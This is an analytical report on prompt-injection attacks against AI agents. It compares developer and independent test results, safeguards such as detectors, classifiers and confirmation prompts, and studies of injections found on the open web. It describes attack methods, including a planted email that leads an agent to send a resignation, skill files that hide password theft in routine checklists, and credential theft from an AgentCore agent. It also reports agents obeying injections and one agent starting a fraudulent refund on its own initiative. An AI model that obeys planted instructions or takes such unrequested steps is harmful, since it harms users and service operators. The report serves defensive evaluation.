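Anthropic's coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5. With everything else unchanged, a new version that Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks succeeded in 90.93%.

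Probes reduced the second figure to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, probes reduced the success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. Probes would therefore protect a user who meets one attack much more than a user whose attacker has 200 tries.

These are coding tasks, so the rates don't apply to browsers. Anthropic also considers the new test much harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. But Anthropic has published no browser test with an attacker this strong, so it is unclear how well auto mode would resist one.

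The success rate also depends on the number of tries. In another Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic reported 1.4% for the same model in its browser test that month.

VentureBeat found a similar pattern in the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. No attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

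### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas describes an attacker, a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to write injections that make a browser agent do something harmful. The attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including the reasoning that OpenAI hides from the public. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

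In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI reports that its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In Lee and colleagues' tests of two open-source agents, by contrast, simple injections that required several actions in a row always failed. Tests that use weak attacks can therefore make long sequences of harmful actions look much less feasible than they are.

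When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards. It had already given all Atlas users a model trained this way. The company also plans to imitate attacks it sees in real use and feed them into the same process.

This is a sensible way to find flaws before criminals do, but the post doesn't show how well it worked, because it doesn't report success rates before or after the update or the number of attempts the attacker needed. Six months later, Wang and colleagues still found serious weaknesses in Atlas, but they tested a later model on different tasks, so their results can't measure the effect of the December update.

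### Google's limits on sites

Google relies more on restrictions outside the model that plans the agent's actions. In the December 2025 post that described the T-shirt purchase, Parker says Chrome is designed to keep two sets of sites for each task. The agent can read sites in the first set, and can also click and type on sites in the second. A separate check that doesn't see web page content determines whether a new site is relevant enough to add.

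Suppose a user asks the agent to compare prices at two shops, and an attacker has planted a review containing an instruction to enter the user's address on an unrelated site. The agent might follow the instruction, but the browser should block it from using that site, whether or not the planning model recognises the attack.

The limits would do less against an attacker who needs only the sites that the task requires. If a review persuades the agent to buy a different product from the same shop, as in StakeBench, the agent doesn't visit a forbidden site that the browser could block. A message that makes an email agent forward a document also requires no forbidden site, because the agent already needs permission to send email.

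Google's post doesn't report how often attacks succeed with and without the limits, or how many legitimate tasks the limits interrupt. The only outside evidence is discouraging but narrow. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could read content embedded from another site.

Perplexity has published more data than Google, but its BrowseSafe++ results are about its detector and other companies' models, not its own browser.

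### What each safeguard prevents

Each safeguard makes at least one of the six conditions for harm less likely to hold. A detector can keep the agent from reading an injection, or warn it not to obey. Restricting the agent's access limits what it can do after it obeys. The table gives each safeguard's measured effect where a developer or outside researcher has published one.

| Safeguard | Condition it works against | Measured effect on attacks | Likely cost to the user |
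|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on incoming content | The agent reads and obeys the text | From 8.0% to 1.4% on one browser test, from 17.6% to 16.7% on a harder one (both Opus 4.5) | False alarms |
| Detector plus a classifier for actions | The agent also completes the action | From 2.64% to 0% of attempts (Fable 5.1) | Legitimate actions blocked |
| Confirmation prompt | No person stops the action | From 30.9% to 7.6% of tests, if the user is attentive (Operator, in RedTeamCUA) | Interruptions |
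| Blocked sites, or a list of approved ones | The agent meets the text, or can reach the attacker's site | No figure | Some tasks become impossible |
| Logged-out mode | The agent has access to accounts | No figure | No help with email, orders or banking |

The developers' documents report much more about security than about usefulness. The injection section of the Fable 5.1 card gives no false-positive rate for the probes and no figure for how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted, so readers can't tell from the published zero how much auto mode reduces usefulness. The loss can be noticeable, as it was with Perplexity's detector.

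Using two layers should help if they fail for different reasons. If a detector misses 10% of attacks, and the action classifier misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. Anthropic notes that one layer checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out, so an attack must defeat both. But they might share some weaknesses. The action classifier compares each action with the user's request, so it should flag an agent that emails a stranger during a shopping task. It would probably be worse at catching an agent that buys a slightly worse product, because the user did ask it to buy something.

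### Confirmation prompts and warning fatigue

A confirmation prompt can stop an attack even after it has fooled the model, but only if the user reads the prompt, understands what the agent is about to do and notices that the action is wrong.

People get worse at spotting dangerous requests when they see many harmless ones, a problem known as warning fatigue. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 20 times a day, and one of those requests a year results from an attack. Only one request in 7,300 would be dangerous, and a user who had approved thousands of harmless ones would be likely to approve it too. These figures are invented, but any product that asks for approval of routine clicks will have a similar problem.

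One solution is to ask the user less often. Atlas asks about consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI advises users to check both the action and the information it will share. Atlas also has a Watch Mode, which Fortune (2025) describes as a way to keep users aware and in control when the agent is on sensitive sites. According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks before it visits certain banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password or makes a payment.

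Anthropic has gone further and handed most approval decisions to a classifier. Its Chrome extension used to need the user's approval for every action, but the agent can now proceed when the classifier judges an action safe and consistent with the request. Users can return to manual approval. According to Anthropic's user guidance, the automated check can access the latest screenshot and the company may keep a copy, so users give up some privacy for the convenience.

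A classifier can check every action without fatigue, but it can also make the same mistake for every user at once. When an attack depends on people approving a strange request, some of them will usually refuse. None of these companies' posts reports how often real users approve a harmful action, so we can't tell whether the change made people safer. The best evidence on approval prompts is still the RedTeamCUA result in the table, which is based on an assumption that the user is attentive, not on observations of real users.

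OpenAI also advises users to give the agent a specific task. If a user asks an agent to read the inbox and do whatever is needed, an attacker's instructions can more easily look legitimate. The advice is plausible and easy to follow, but OpenAI reports no measurement of how much it helps.

### Can outsiders check these results?

Developers have good reasons to keep some attacks private. Publishing an attack could help criminals, and a model might later see it in training, which would spoil the test. Developers also have some of the strongest attackers to test with. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's hidden reasoning, and Anthropic's draws on professional red-teamers and on attacks seen in real use.

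Outsiders can't rerun a private test, and Anthropic has changed its methods so often that its figures are hard to compare. The model that graded the November 2025 results is no longer available, so Anthropic has moved to a different grading process that it says produces fewer false positives. One of Anthropic's system cards from June 2026 includes a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, among its injection tests, but the Fable 5.1 card does not.

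Gray Swan's benchmark shows how much such a change can matter. Opus 5's own system card gave an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, as The Decoder reported. The Fable 5.1 card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two tests, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test also included the switch to older models. A reader comparing the two cards might have thought that Opus 5 had become less secure.

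These changes are defensible, because replacing a test that every model passes is better than continuing to advertise a 0% attack success rate. However, a developer can keep citing a figure after retiring the test behind it. Anthropic tells users in its guidance that attacks on Opus 4.8 with the current safeguards succeed less than 0.08% of the time. It describes the test behind that figure as combining techniques known to be effective, which closely matches the November 2025 test it has retired for newer models. In the harder browser test, with the safeguards off, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about one time in six.

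Developers also have a commercial interest in good results. Anthropic cites its test results as a reason for offering the Chrome extension to all paying customers. The Fable 5.1 card reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. But Anthropic has also published results that make its products look bad, including the 90.93% for Opus 5, which counts in favour of its honesty.

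The Gray Swan comparison is the closest thing to an independent check. Gray Swan ran it, and built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes as well as the developers. But Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with Shade. The benchmark covers coding, tools and graphical interfaces, with no separate results for web browsers. Gray Swan also found a mistake in its earlier testing: some runs labelled in previous system cards as having the model's reasoning turned off had left it on. It corrected the error for the Fable 5.1 card.

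No outside group has repeated Anthropic's browser test, and the nearest outside studies found much higher attack success rates. In its card, Anthropic reported that attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios, while Wang and colleagues made Comet leak private data in 61% of runs with the same model. Attackers in BrowseSafe++ succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 30.66% of tasks within 64 tries, whereas Anthropic's attacks on it worked in 2 of 110 scenarios within ten. These results don't prove Anthropic wrong, because Comet is another company's software, the BrowseSafe++ agents had no product safeguards, and both studies used different attacks and goals from Anthropic's. But they do show that a low rate in the developer's own test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

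Anthropic could release its retired browser test so that outsiders can check more of its work. This would carry little risk because the attacks no longer succeed against its newer models. Researchers could then check the scenarios and grading program for errors. Anthropic would first have to make sure the attacks don't still work on other companies' agents.

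## Do results for one model or kind of agent hold for another?

It is risky for a company to test a model once and apply the result wherever it uses that model. Saban's June 2026 study tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in two settings. The attacks almost never worked when the models browsed websites, but when the models wrote code, one method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs.

### The browser tests

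Saban built eight imitation sites: a staff portal, a project dashboard, a help desk, a bank, a shop, an email service, a forum and a settings page. The agent saw each page as both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and had 10 to 15 steps to finish a task such as requesting leave. Saban wrote 56 attack texts by hand and placed them in pop-ups, hidden text, notes beside forms and similar places. Some were meant to steal data and others only to make the agent stop early.

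The main result is that attacks succeeded in 0 of 140 runs on multi-step tasks, across four sets of tests.

| Test | Models | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack from each of eight categories, on two tasks | Both | 36, of which 4 had no attack | 0 |
| Changes to existing parts of a page, such as rewritten labels | Both | 40 | 0 |
| Attacks under four different system prompts | Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 0 |
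| Hand-written versions of published attacks | Both | 40 | 0 |

Only the last 40 runs test whether published attacks still work. For these, Saban imitated the techniques of RL-Hammer, WASP, TRAP and MUZZLE from their written descriptions, and tried ten texts on two tasks. GPT-5.4 did not finish the email task in any of its ten runs, and Sonnet failed in two. None of the attacks succeeded in the other 28 runs, where the agent completed the user's task, but with so few runs the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%.

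The third set of tests varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One version told the agent to follow any instructions it saw on the page, but Sonnet 4.6 still ignored the attacks. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not its prompt. That conclusion is reasonable for these attacks, although 24 runs split among four prompts is a small test.

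The software that recorded the zeros can detect successful attacks. On short reading tasks, it recorded them against two older models, in 17 of 276 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19 of 276 with GPT-4o. Nearly all of these attacks involved telling the agent that its work was already done.

### The excluded bank task

Saban excluded one task from the 140 runs. In that task, the user asked the agent to read a bank balance. The page showed $8,432.67, but the scoring program checked for $12,450, so it marked correct answers as wrong. A banner falsely announcing that the work was finished made each model stop once on this task without giving the balance.

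Saban describes the exclusion as cautious, but it removes the only two successful attacks. The outdated balance spoiled the measurement of whether the agent had done the user's task, but didn't affect whether it obeyed the banner. Including the task gives 2 successful attacks in 158 runs, or 1.3%, with an upper limit of 4.5%. Saban publishes the figures with and without the task, and the one that includes it is better to quote. The two attacks did little harm because they only made the agent stop working, but they show that hand-written text could still influence these models.

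### The automated attack

Saban also tried an automated attacker, which added random strings of text to five of the hand-written attacks. It tried each attack five times on each of two tasks, for 50 runs per model. None of the 100 runs across the two models succeeded. The trial cost about $10.

The attacker was supposed to keep the highest-scoring strings and vary them. But its only feedback was whether an attack had succeeded, and none did, so it never found a better string to build on. Its five tries were close to five blind guesses, while RL-Hammer made about 99,000 training attempts. Saban doesn't claim that stronger attackers would fail, and warns readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that agents are safe to deploy.

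### Higher rates for the same models in other browser tests

Other tests of the same two models produced more successes. Saban ran 50 cases from VPI-Bench, a public benchmark of attacks that agents see in screenshots, and reported them separately from the 140. The agents started to follow 1 of 30 attacks in pop-ups, but 5 of 20 in emails and chat messages. In most of those five runs, the agent opened an outside site, where a real login page stopped it. An attacker who used a fake site without that obstacle might have got further.

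The difference is much larger in Wang and colleagues' tests of Comet. Handwritten attacks succeeded in 61% of runs with Sonnet 4.6, and the results for GPT-5.4 were broadly similar.

The tests differed in ways that could have affected the results. Wang and colleagues' agents already held private information and were writing on the attacked page at the user's request. They only had to include the wrong information, which is a smaller departure from the task than abandoning a leave request to visit a strange address. Comet's own software may also have contributed. A success rate is therefore specific to the model, product and task tested, even when both tests involve web pages.

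### The same models as coding agents

For the coding tests, Saban used skill files, which give an agent extra instructions and often contain commands for it to run. Developers download them from public collections or get them from colleagues. A developer asked for something ordinary, such as saving recent changes to a project, and the agent loaded a skill file that an attacker had written, usually to steal passwords or source code. A language model read the record of each run and counted the attack as a success only if the agent had carried out the specific harmful goal.

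| Model | Strongest method | All methods reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 runs (100%) | 40 of 120 (33%), three methods |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (67%), six methods |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88%) |

The most effective method depended on the model. A file that hid the theft in a long checklist of routine steps always worked on Sonnet 4.6, while the other two methods never did. One of those two was the most effective against GPT-5.4. Someone who tested Sonnet with only that method would have recorded no successes and might have called the model safe.

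This also makes the averages hard to interpret. Sonnet's 33% comes from one method that worked every time and two that never did. Testing a fourth method that failed would have lowered the average to 25% without making any user safer. For a developer who might load a malicious skill file, the 100% success rate of that method is more informative.

The agents ran in a sandbox that returned prepared responses to their commands, so no real code or passwords were at risk. Saban doesn't claim that public collections contain files like these. The results show that such a file could work if a developer loaded it, but they don't show how often developers load such files.

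### Does optimised wording explain the gap with earlier studies?

The browser result was near zero, while several earlier studies found rates of 42% to 98%. Saban argues that this is because automated training finds odd wording that models haven't learned to reject, while text that a person would write resembles the examples used in safety training.

RL-Hammer fits this explanation, since its wording came from automated training. But WASP and TRAP used fixed attack texts, so optimised wording can't explain their results. Those studies also tested older models, and in Anthropic's own browser test, far fewer attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 than against Sonnet 4.5. Better training of newer models could explain much of the gap.

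Wang and colleagues made their attacks on BrowserOS more successful by optimising the wording automatically. But even before that, their handwritten text worked in about a fifth of runs with GPT-5.4, a model Saban also tested.

### Does browser-focused training explain the gap with coding?

Saban's second explanation is that developers have trained their models mainly against attacks in web pages, because researchers have published many browser tests and fewer tests of skill files. Developers don't publish their training data, so this is an inference from the number of public tests.

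DTap gives this some support, because Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks much better in the web-browsing cases than overall. The agent running Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse in the browser than overall, so if training explains the pattern, the training differs between developers.

Coding agents are not always easier to attack than agents that use a graphical interface. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks worked through a graphical interface but never in a restricted coding environment.

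Several other differences between Saban's two benchmarks could produce the same gap:

- **Purpose of the file.** An agent is supposed to follow a skill file, whereas it is supposed to treat a web page as information. Saban replies that the user is honest and the author hostile in both cases. That is true, but the model still has a better reason to obey the file.
- **Fit with the task.** Copying a project to another server or running a setup script is normal in programming. Many of the browser attacks asked for something that had little to do with the user's request.
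- **Choice of attacks.** The coding benchmark contains 54 attack methods numbered in sequence, and the Sonnet figures come from three of them. If Saban improved or selected methods after seeing which ones worked, the coding attacks had an advantage that the browser attacks lacked.
- **Scoring.** Programs looked for markers in the browser tests, and a language model judged the coding tests. When Saban checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, at least 90% agreed, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 100%.

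A better comparison would put an identically worded harmful request in a web page, an ordinary document and a skill file. The same agent would read all three, and each attack would be judged by the same criterion for success. If the agent ignored the request in the document but obeyed it in the skill file, the likely cause would be its trust in skill files. If it obeyed the request in both but ignored it in the web page, training focused on browsers would be a more plausible explanation.

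The cause remains uncertain until someone runs that test. Whatever the cause, Sonnet 4.6's low success rate in one set of browser tests would have been a very poor guide to its behaviour with a malicious skill file.

### Can anyone repeat the earlier results?

Saban also checked whether outsiders could reproduce the headline figures from six earlier studies: the five in the first rows of the table below and a 2024 study of pop-ups by Zhang, Yu and Yang. For each study, Saban recorded whether companies still offered the models in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released their attack text.

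| Study | Tested models still available | Attack text released |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o yes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet no | No, but the trained attacker is available |
| WASP | No, for the model behind the headline figure | No |
| TRAP | Some | No |
| RedTeamCUA | Yes | No |
| MUZZLE | Some | No |
| Pop-ups | Yes, as an older model | Partly |

Saban concludes that four of the six combine a retired model with unreleased attack text, so nobody can fully reproduce their figures. But the table clearly shows both problems only for WASP. It lists RedTeamCUA's models as available, although another passage in the same paper reports that Anthropic has retired all its Claude 3 models, which would include one of them. Even WASP's entry is open to question, because other researchers still run its attacks on newer models. The count of four is therefore best treated as one auditor's estimate.

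However, a company can withdraw a closed model at any time, and outsiders then have no copy to test. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the source of WASP's figure of 58% for agents that started to follow an attack, but Anthropic retired the model first.

If researchers have an attack's text, they can test it on newer models even when the original model is no longer available. If they have only the original model, they can still test how well it resists other attacks. Without either, they can't repeat the original test. They can try to recreate the attack on a new model, but if it succeeds less often, they can't tell whether the model is better or their version of the attack is weaker. Both the model and the attack text are missing for Saban's 40 runs.

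Saban released the imitation sites, attack texts, software and records of individual runs, and recommends that others release their optimised text or the model that produced it. Saban says the release is safe because the browser attacks fail on leading models. But it also includes the skill files, one of which worked on Sonnet 4.6 every time, so sharing those only on request would have been safer.

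### Ordinary website flaws reached through an agent

Results may carry over better when the weakness lies in conventional software. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested this in October 2026 by making the agent's own user the attacker. The user already knows of a flaw in a web service and asks the agent to exploit it. This is not prompt injection, because nobody plants text to deceive the agent.

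The question matters because some services now let agents call their functions directly instead of navigating web pages. A shop might offer one function for finding an order and another for returning it. This might block many attacks, because the service offers fewer functions and the agent might refuse a malicious request.

Yang and Hu collected 44 known vulnerabilities from 12 families of web software, including WordPress, the PrestaShop online store and training applications with deliberate flaws. They tried to exploit each one under three conditions:

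1. The attacker used the service's ordinary web interface.
2. A script called the functions that the service offers to agents.
3. An AI agent called the same functions at the attacker's request.

All 44 attacks worked under the first condition because the researchers had included only flaws they could reproduce. Any drop in successful attacks between the first and second conditions comes from the new interface, and any further drop comes from the agent. The researchers designed the functions around ordinary tasks, without looking at the vulnerabilities, and didn't change them once the security tests began. They didn't count an agent's claim of success, and instead used separate checks for whether protected data had leaked or the service's records had changed.

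In the main test, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 used one function for each ordinary task. The attack still worked in 40 of the 44 cases (91%), and the script succeeded in the same 40. The other four attacks needed a function or an input that the interface didn't offer. A case counted as a success if any attempt worked, with five attempts for each wording of the request.

| Kind of vulnerability | What the attack needs | Still worked through the agent |
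|---|---|---|
| Input precision | Exact control of a value sent to the service | 17 of 18 |
| Application logic | A valid request that breaks a rule, such as who may see an order | 14 of 15 |
| Resource handling | Access to files or other protected resources | 9 of 11 |

These groups are too small to show that one kind of flaw survives better than another.

The choice of agent made little difference. Attacks also succeeded in 40 cases against Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 38 against Grok Build with Grok 4.7. Two fewer succeeded against Grok Build because it made faulty calls or gave up, and one of those two worked when the researchers doubled the agent's limits on time, calls and text. Grok Build also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 76% of attempts compared with 82% for Claude Code and 83% for Codex. So its slightly lower attack rate is another case of an agent looking safer because it is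 less capable.

Yang and Hu counted a case as lost only if every attempt failed. No agent lost a case by refusing, even though some requests stated the malicious outcome openly. In DTap, agents refused nearly all openly harmful goals. The two results are not directly comparable, because an agent in Yang and Hu's tests could have refused some attempts and accepted others without losing the case. Still, developers shouldn't assume that an agent that refuses in one setting will refuse in another.

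In one case, the agent made the attack easier. The attacker wanted a refund without returning an item and asked the agent only for the final step. The agent looked up the order and started the return by itself, and the service paid the refund. Nothing happened when the researchers replayed only the step the attacker had requested.

### The cost of a narrower interface

Yang and Hu then kept Claude Code and changed the interface. The widest version offered every documented operation of the service. The narrowest accepted a written request, which a separate model on the service's side converted into one of a limited set of actions. The researchers used 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much the changes hindered honest users.

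| Interface | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks supported | Ordinary task attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every documented operation | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | 89% |
| One function per task | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) | 82% |
| Written requests only | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 41% |

The narrowest interface stopped more than half the attacks but supported fewer than half the ordinary tasks. A service could stop every attack by offering no functions, so the 39% alone is not evidence of good security.

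Some of the protection also came from restricting inputs. All three interfaces supported the same 21 ordinary tasks, which corresponded to 17 of the vulnerabilities. The attack worked in 16 of those 17 cases with the widest interface, 15 with one function per task, and 9 with written requests, the narrowest interface. In six of the eight cases that the narrowest interface stopped, it found the right action but discarded the attacker's harmful input because it wasn't the expected type of value. A service might therefore gain some safety by restricting what each function accepts without removing the function, though 17 cases are too few to estimate how much.

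Yang and Hu built the interfaces themselves and chose the vulnerabilities for variety, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how many flaws remain exploitable in real services. Their software also approved every action automatically. That is realistic when the attacker is the user, but they didn't test whether approval prompts would protect an honest user from planted text.

The study does show that the choice among three agents from different companies made almost no difference to attacks on the same flawed services. Repairing a missing permission check in the service would protect it from users of any agent, whereas training one agent to refuse would protect it only from that agent's users.

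### One agent that could expose all the others

A disclosure about Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's cloud platform for AI agents, makes a similar point about permissions. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports findings that Zenity published on 8 October 2026. Someone who could chat with one publicly available agent could obtain its access credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region. Zenity's researchers could reach source code, private conversations and stored keys for other services.

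They could also alter other agents' long-term memory. The stolen credentials expired after some hours, but a false memory could keep influencing an agent's replies to people who trusted it.

The first step required an agent to comply with a request, so it might work better on some models than on others. The permissions that Amazon attached to agents by default determined how far the attacker could go afterwards. If a customer had given each agent narrow permissions, the damage would have been limited to the first agent, whatever model it ran.

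Cornelißen's account of Amazon's response follows Zenity's timeline. Zenity reported the theft of credentials in December 2025 and the broad permissions in January 2026. Amazon made the first step harder in February but had not changed the permissions by 22 June. By 29 September, it had removed the default permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets. Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls the behaviour "expected and documented".

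Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that a starter toolkit for AgentCore created permissions broad enough for one agent to compromise every other agent in an account. Two companies therefore found the same kind of weakness, although both sell security products. Neither finding shows how many customers had a public agent with these permissions, or that criminals exploited one.

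### What a study must publish for others to reuse its result

Readers need to know which parts of a test have changed before they apply its published success rate to another model or product. The table lists what researchers should publish and how omitting each item can mislead readers.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | In Anthropic's browser test, the rate fell from 49.36% to 1.29% between two versions of Sonnet |
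| Agent software, system prompt and safeguards | Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly every attack in Saban's browser tests but leaked data in 61% of runs in Comet |
| The user's task and where the attack text appears | A web page and a skill file gave opposite results on the same models |
| The attack text or the trained attacker, at least on request | An imitation that fails doesn't show that the original would fail |
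| How many methods and tries the researchers used, including those they discarded | The best of 54 methods is a different measure from the average of three |
| The scoring rule and every excluded case | One excluded task changed Saban's result from 2 of 158 to 0 of 140 |
| Results on ordinary tasks | A narrow interface or a weak agent can stop attacks by failing at everything |
| A record of each run | Others can score the runs again after the model has gone |

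Records of individual runs are especially useful because they remain available after the model is retired. Shaw, for example, exposed an inflated success rate by rescoring old runs, without running any model. Records can't show how an agent would have responded to different text, so researchers should also include at least one open model in each test. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and run new attacks on it years later.

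Even if a paper reports its test in full, that doesn't guarantee that its attack success rate will hold for another agent. A company that changes the model, the agent's tools or the kind of content the agent reads should run the test again on its own product. If it can do only a few runs, it should start with the attacks that worked best on similar agents, because even one success would reveal a problem, while a few failures would prove very little.

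## What attacks are found on the open web, and do they work?

Researchers wrote or improved most of the attacks described so far, but other people have been planting instructions for AI agents on live websites since at least late 2024. Several teams have searched for these instructions and found them on thousands of pages. Most were crude, and many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI away. No team documented a user who lost money, data or an account because of the instructions.

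These reports are easier to judge if we distinguish three events: somebody planted the text, an agent obeyed it, and a person was harmed as a result. Outsiders can easily see planted text, but evidence that an agent obeyed it or that someone was harmed is usually only in records held by the agent's maker, the user or a bank.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes the largest of these searches. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

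Running an AI detector on that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for fixed phrases. They collected injection phrases from earlier work and swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 variants. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that find computers on the internet by scanning network addresses instead of following links.

The search produced 31,206 matches. The researchers confirmed that 15,387 of these, on 11,722 pages, were instructions meant for an AI. In Common Crawl, only 43% of the matches were such instructions, because the same phrases also appear in tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

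Two reviewers checked the matches in groups with the same wording and position on the page, then checked unclear cases individually. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before a page, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

Most of the injections reuse a small set of texts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all cases. The most common, a request for random numbers from the AI, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the 2,042 in the collection. The 15,387 injections therefore reflect far fewer independent decisions to add one. Many site owners probably copied the text or use software that adds it.

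### Who plants the text, and why

Site operators were responsible for 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supplied to the site, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts.

Laboratory studies have concentrated on attacks planted where ordinary users can write, such as in comments. The attackers in StakeBench, WASP and RedTeamCUA can write only in such places. The low share of attacks found in comments doesn't show that real attackers avoid comments, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and moderators may delete a planted comment before the archive copies the page.

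The researchers also judged the purpose of each injection. Some had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, for example by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
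| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive text appears to be defensive, judging from Khodayari and colleagues' counts, although they class it as offensive. The collection has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of the 1,864 with disruptive text must also have text meant to protect data. The owners were probably trying to spoil the output of scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk. Such text isn't an attempt to get into an ordinary user's bank account, though it could still ruin a summary for that user.

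More dangerous aims were rare. Besides the 13 attempts at data theft, 157 injections contained commands, such as one to delete a database. Another 48 were meant to make AI hiring tools favour a job candidate.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which an agentic browser probably wouldn't pass on to its model. Those injections would fail to meet the second of the six conditions for harm, even if the model would have followed them.

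### What eight pages in a million means

The researchers found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses. That is about 8 per million, or one in 124,000.

As an estimate of the chance that a user's agent will meet an attack, this figure is far too high in one respect, because it includes pranks, notices to scrapers and text that most agents never read. Only 10 pages across all three sources contained attempts at data theft. Even if all 10 were in Common Crawl, they would make up fewer than one in 100 million of its pages.

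It may be too low in another respect, because agents don't visit pages at random. An attacker can push a page up the search results or send the injection by email. The kind of site also matters, since injections were more common on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million than on the 10,000 most popular, and more common on job and shopping sites than on banking sites.

The figure of 8 per million is an undercount. The search could find only known phrases, mostly in English, so it missed reworded attacks and instructions inside images. It also didn't cover email or most pages behind a login. A site could show its injection only to AI agents and send the archive a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound.

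The figure is still useful for designing a detector. It is one-twelfth of the rate assumed in the earlier example of false alarms, where 1 page in 10,000 contained an attack. In a random million pages, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most 8 of these injections.

Planted text can stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. But this figure leaves out pages whose injections had already been removed. When the researchers reloaded pages with injections in their main content in January 2026, about a third of the injections were gone. Some owners had probably removed them, and some sites may have sent the researchers' automated browser a different page.

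### Do the planted texts work?

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
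|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8.0% of trials. The two closed models followed it in 5 of their 800 trials.

The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. A model reading HTML can see that a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of zero. In plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article. This matters in practice because developers often strip pages down to text to save money.

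Some of the difference arose because some models produced nothing useful when given long pages in HTML or raw form. Excluding those failures raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so they explain little of the gap on average. But small models failed most often and were also the most likely to obey injected instructions, so the true gap may be narrower.

The test also underestimates how often models obey injections they read. Only the raw response includes headers, so if one of the 100 injections was in a header, the model could not see it in the other three forms. Those trials still count as resistance.

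In six trials across all 13 models, the model obeyed an injection even though it recognised it as one. The closed models pointed out an injection in 25% of their trials.

All of these trials tested summaries rather than actions. An injection counted as successful if it made the model switch to German, even though that would not cause any financial loss. An agent with tools might obey injections less often, because a request for payment is more suspicious than a request to change language, or more often, because it reads more pages and takes more steps.

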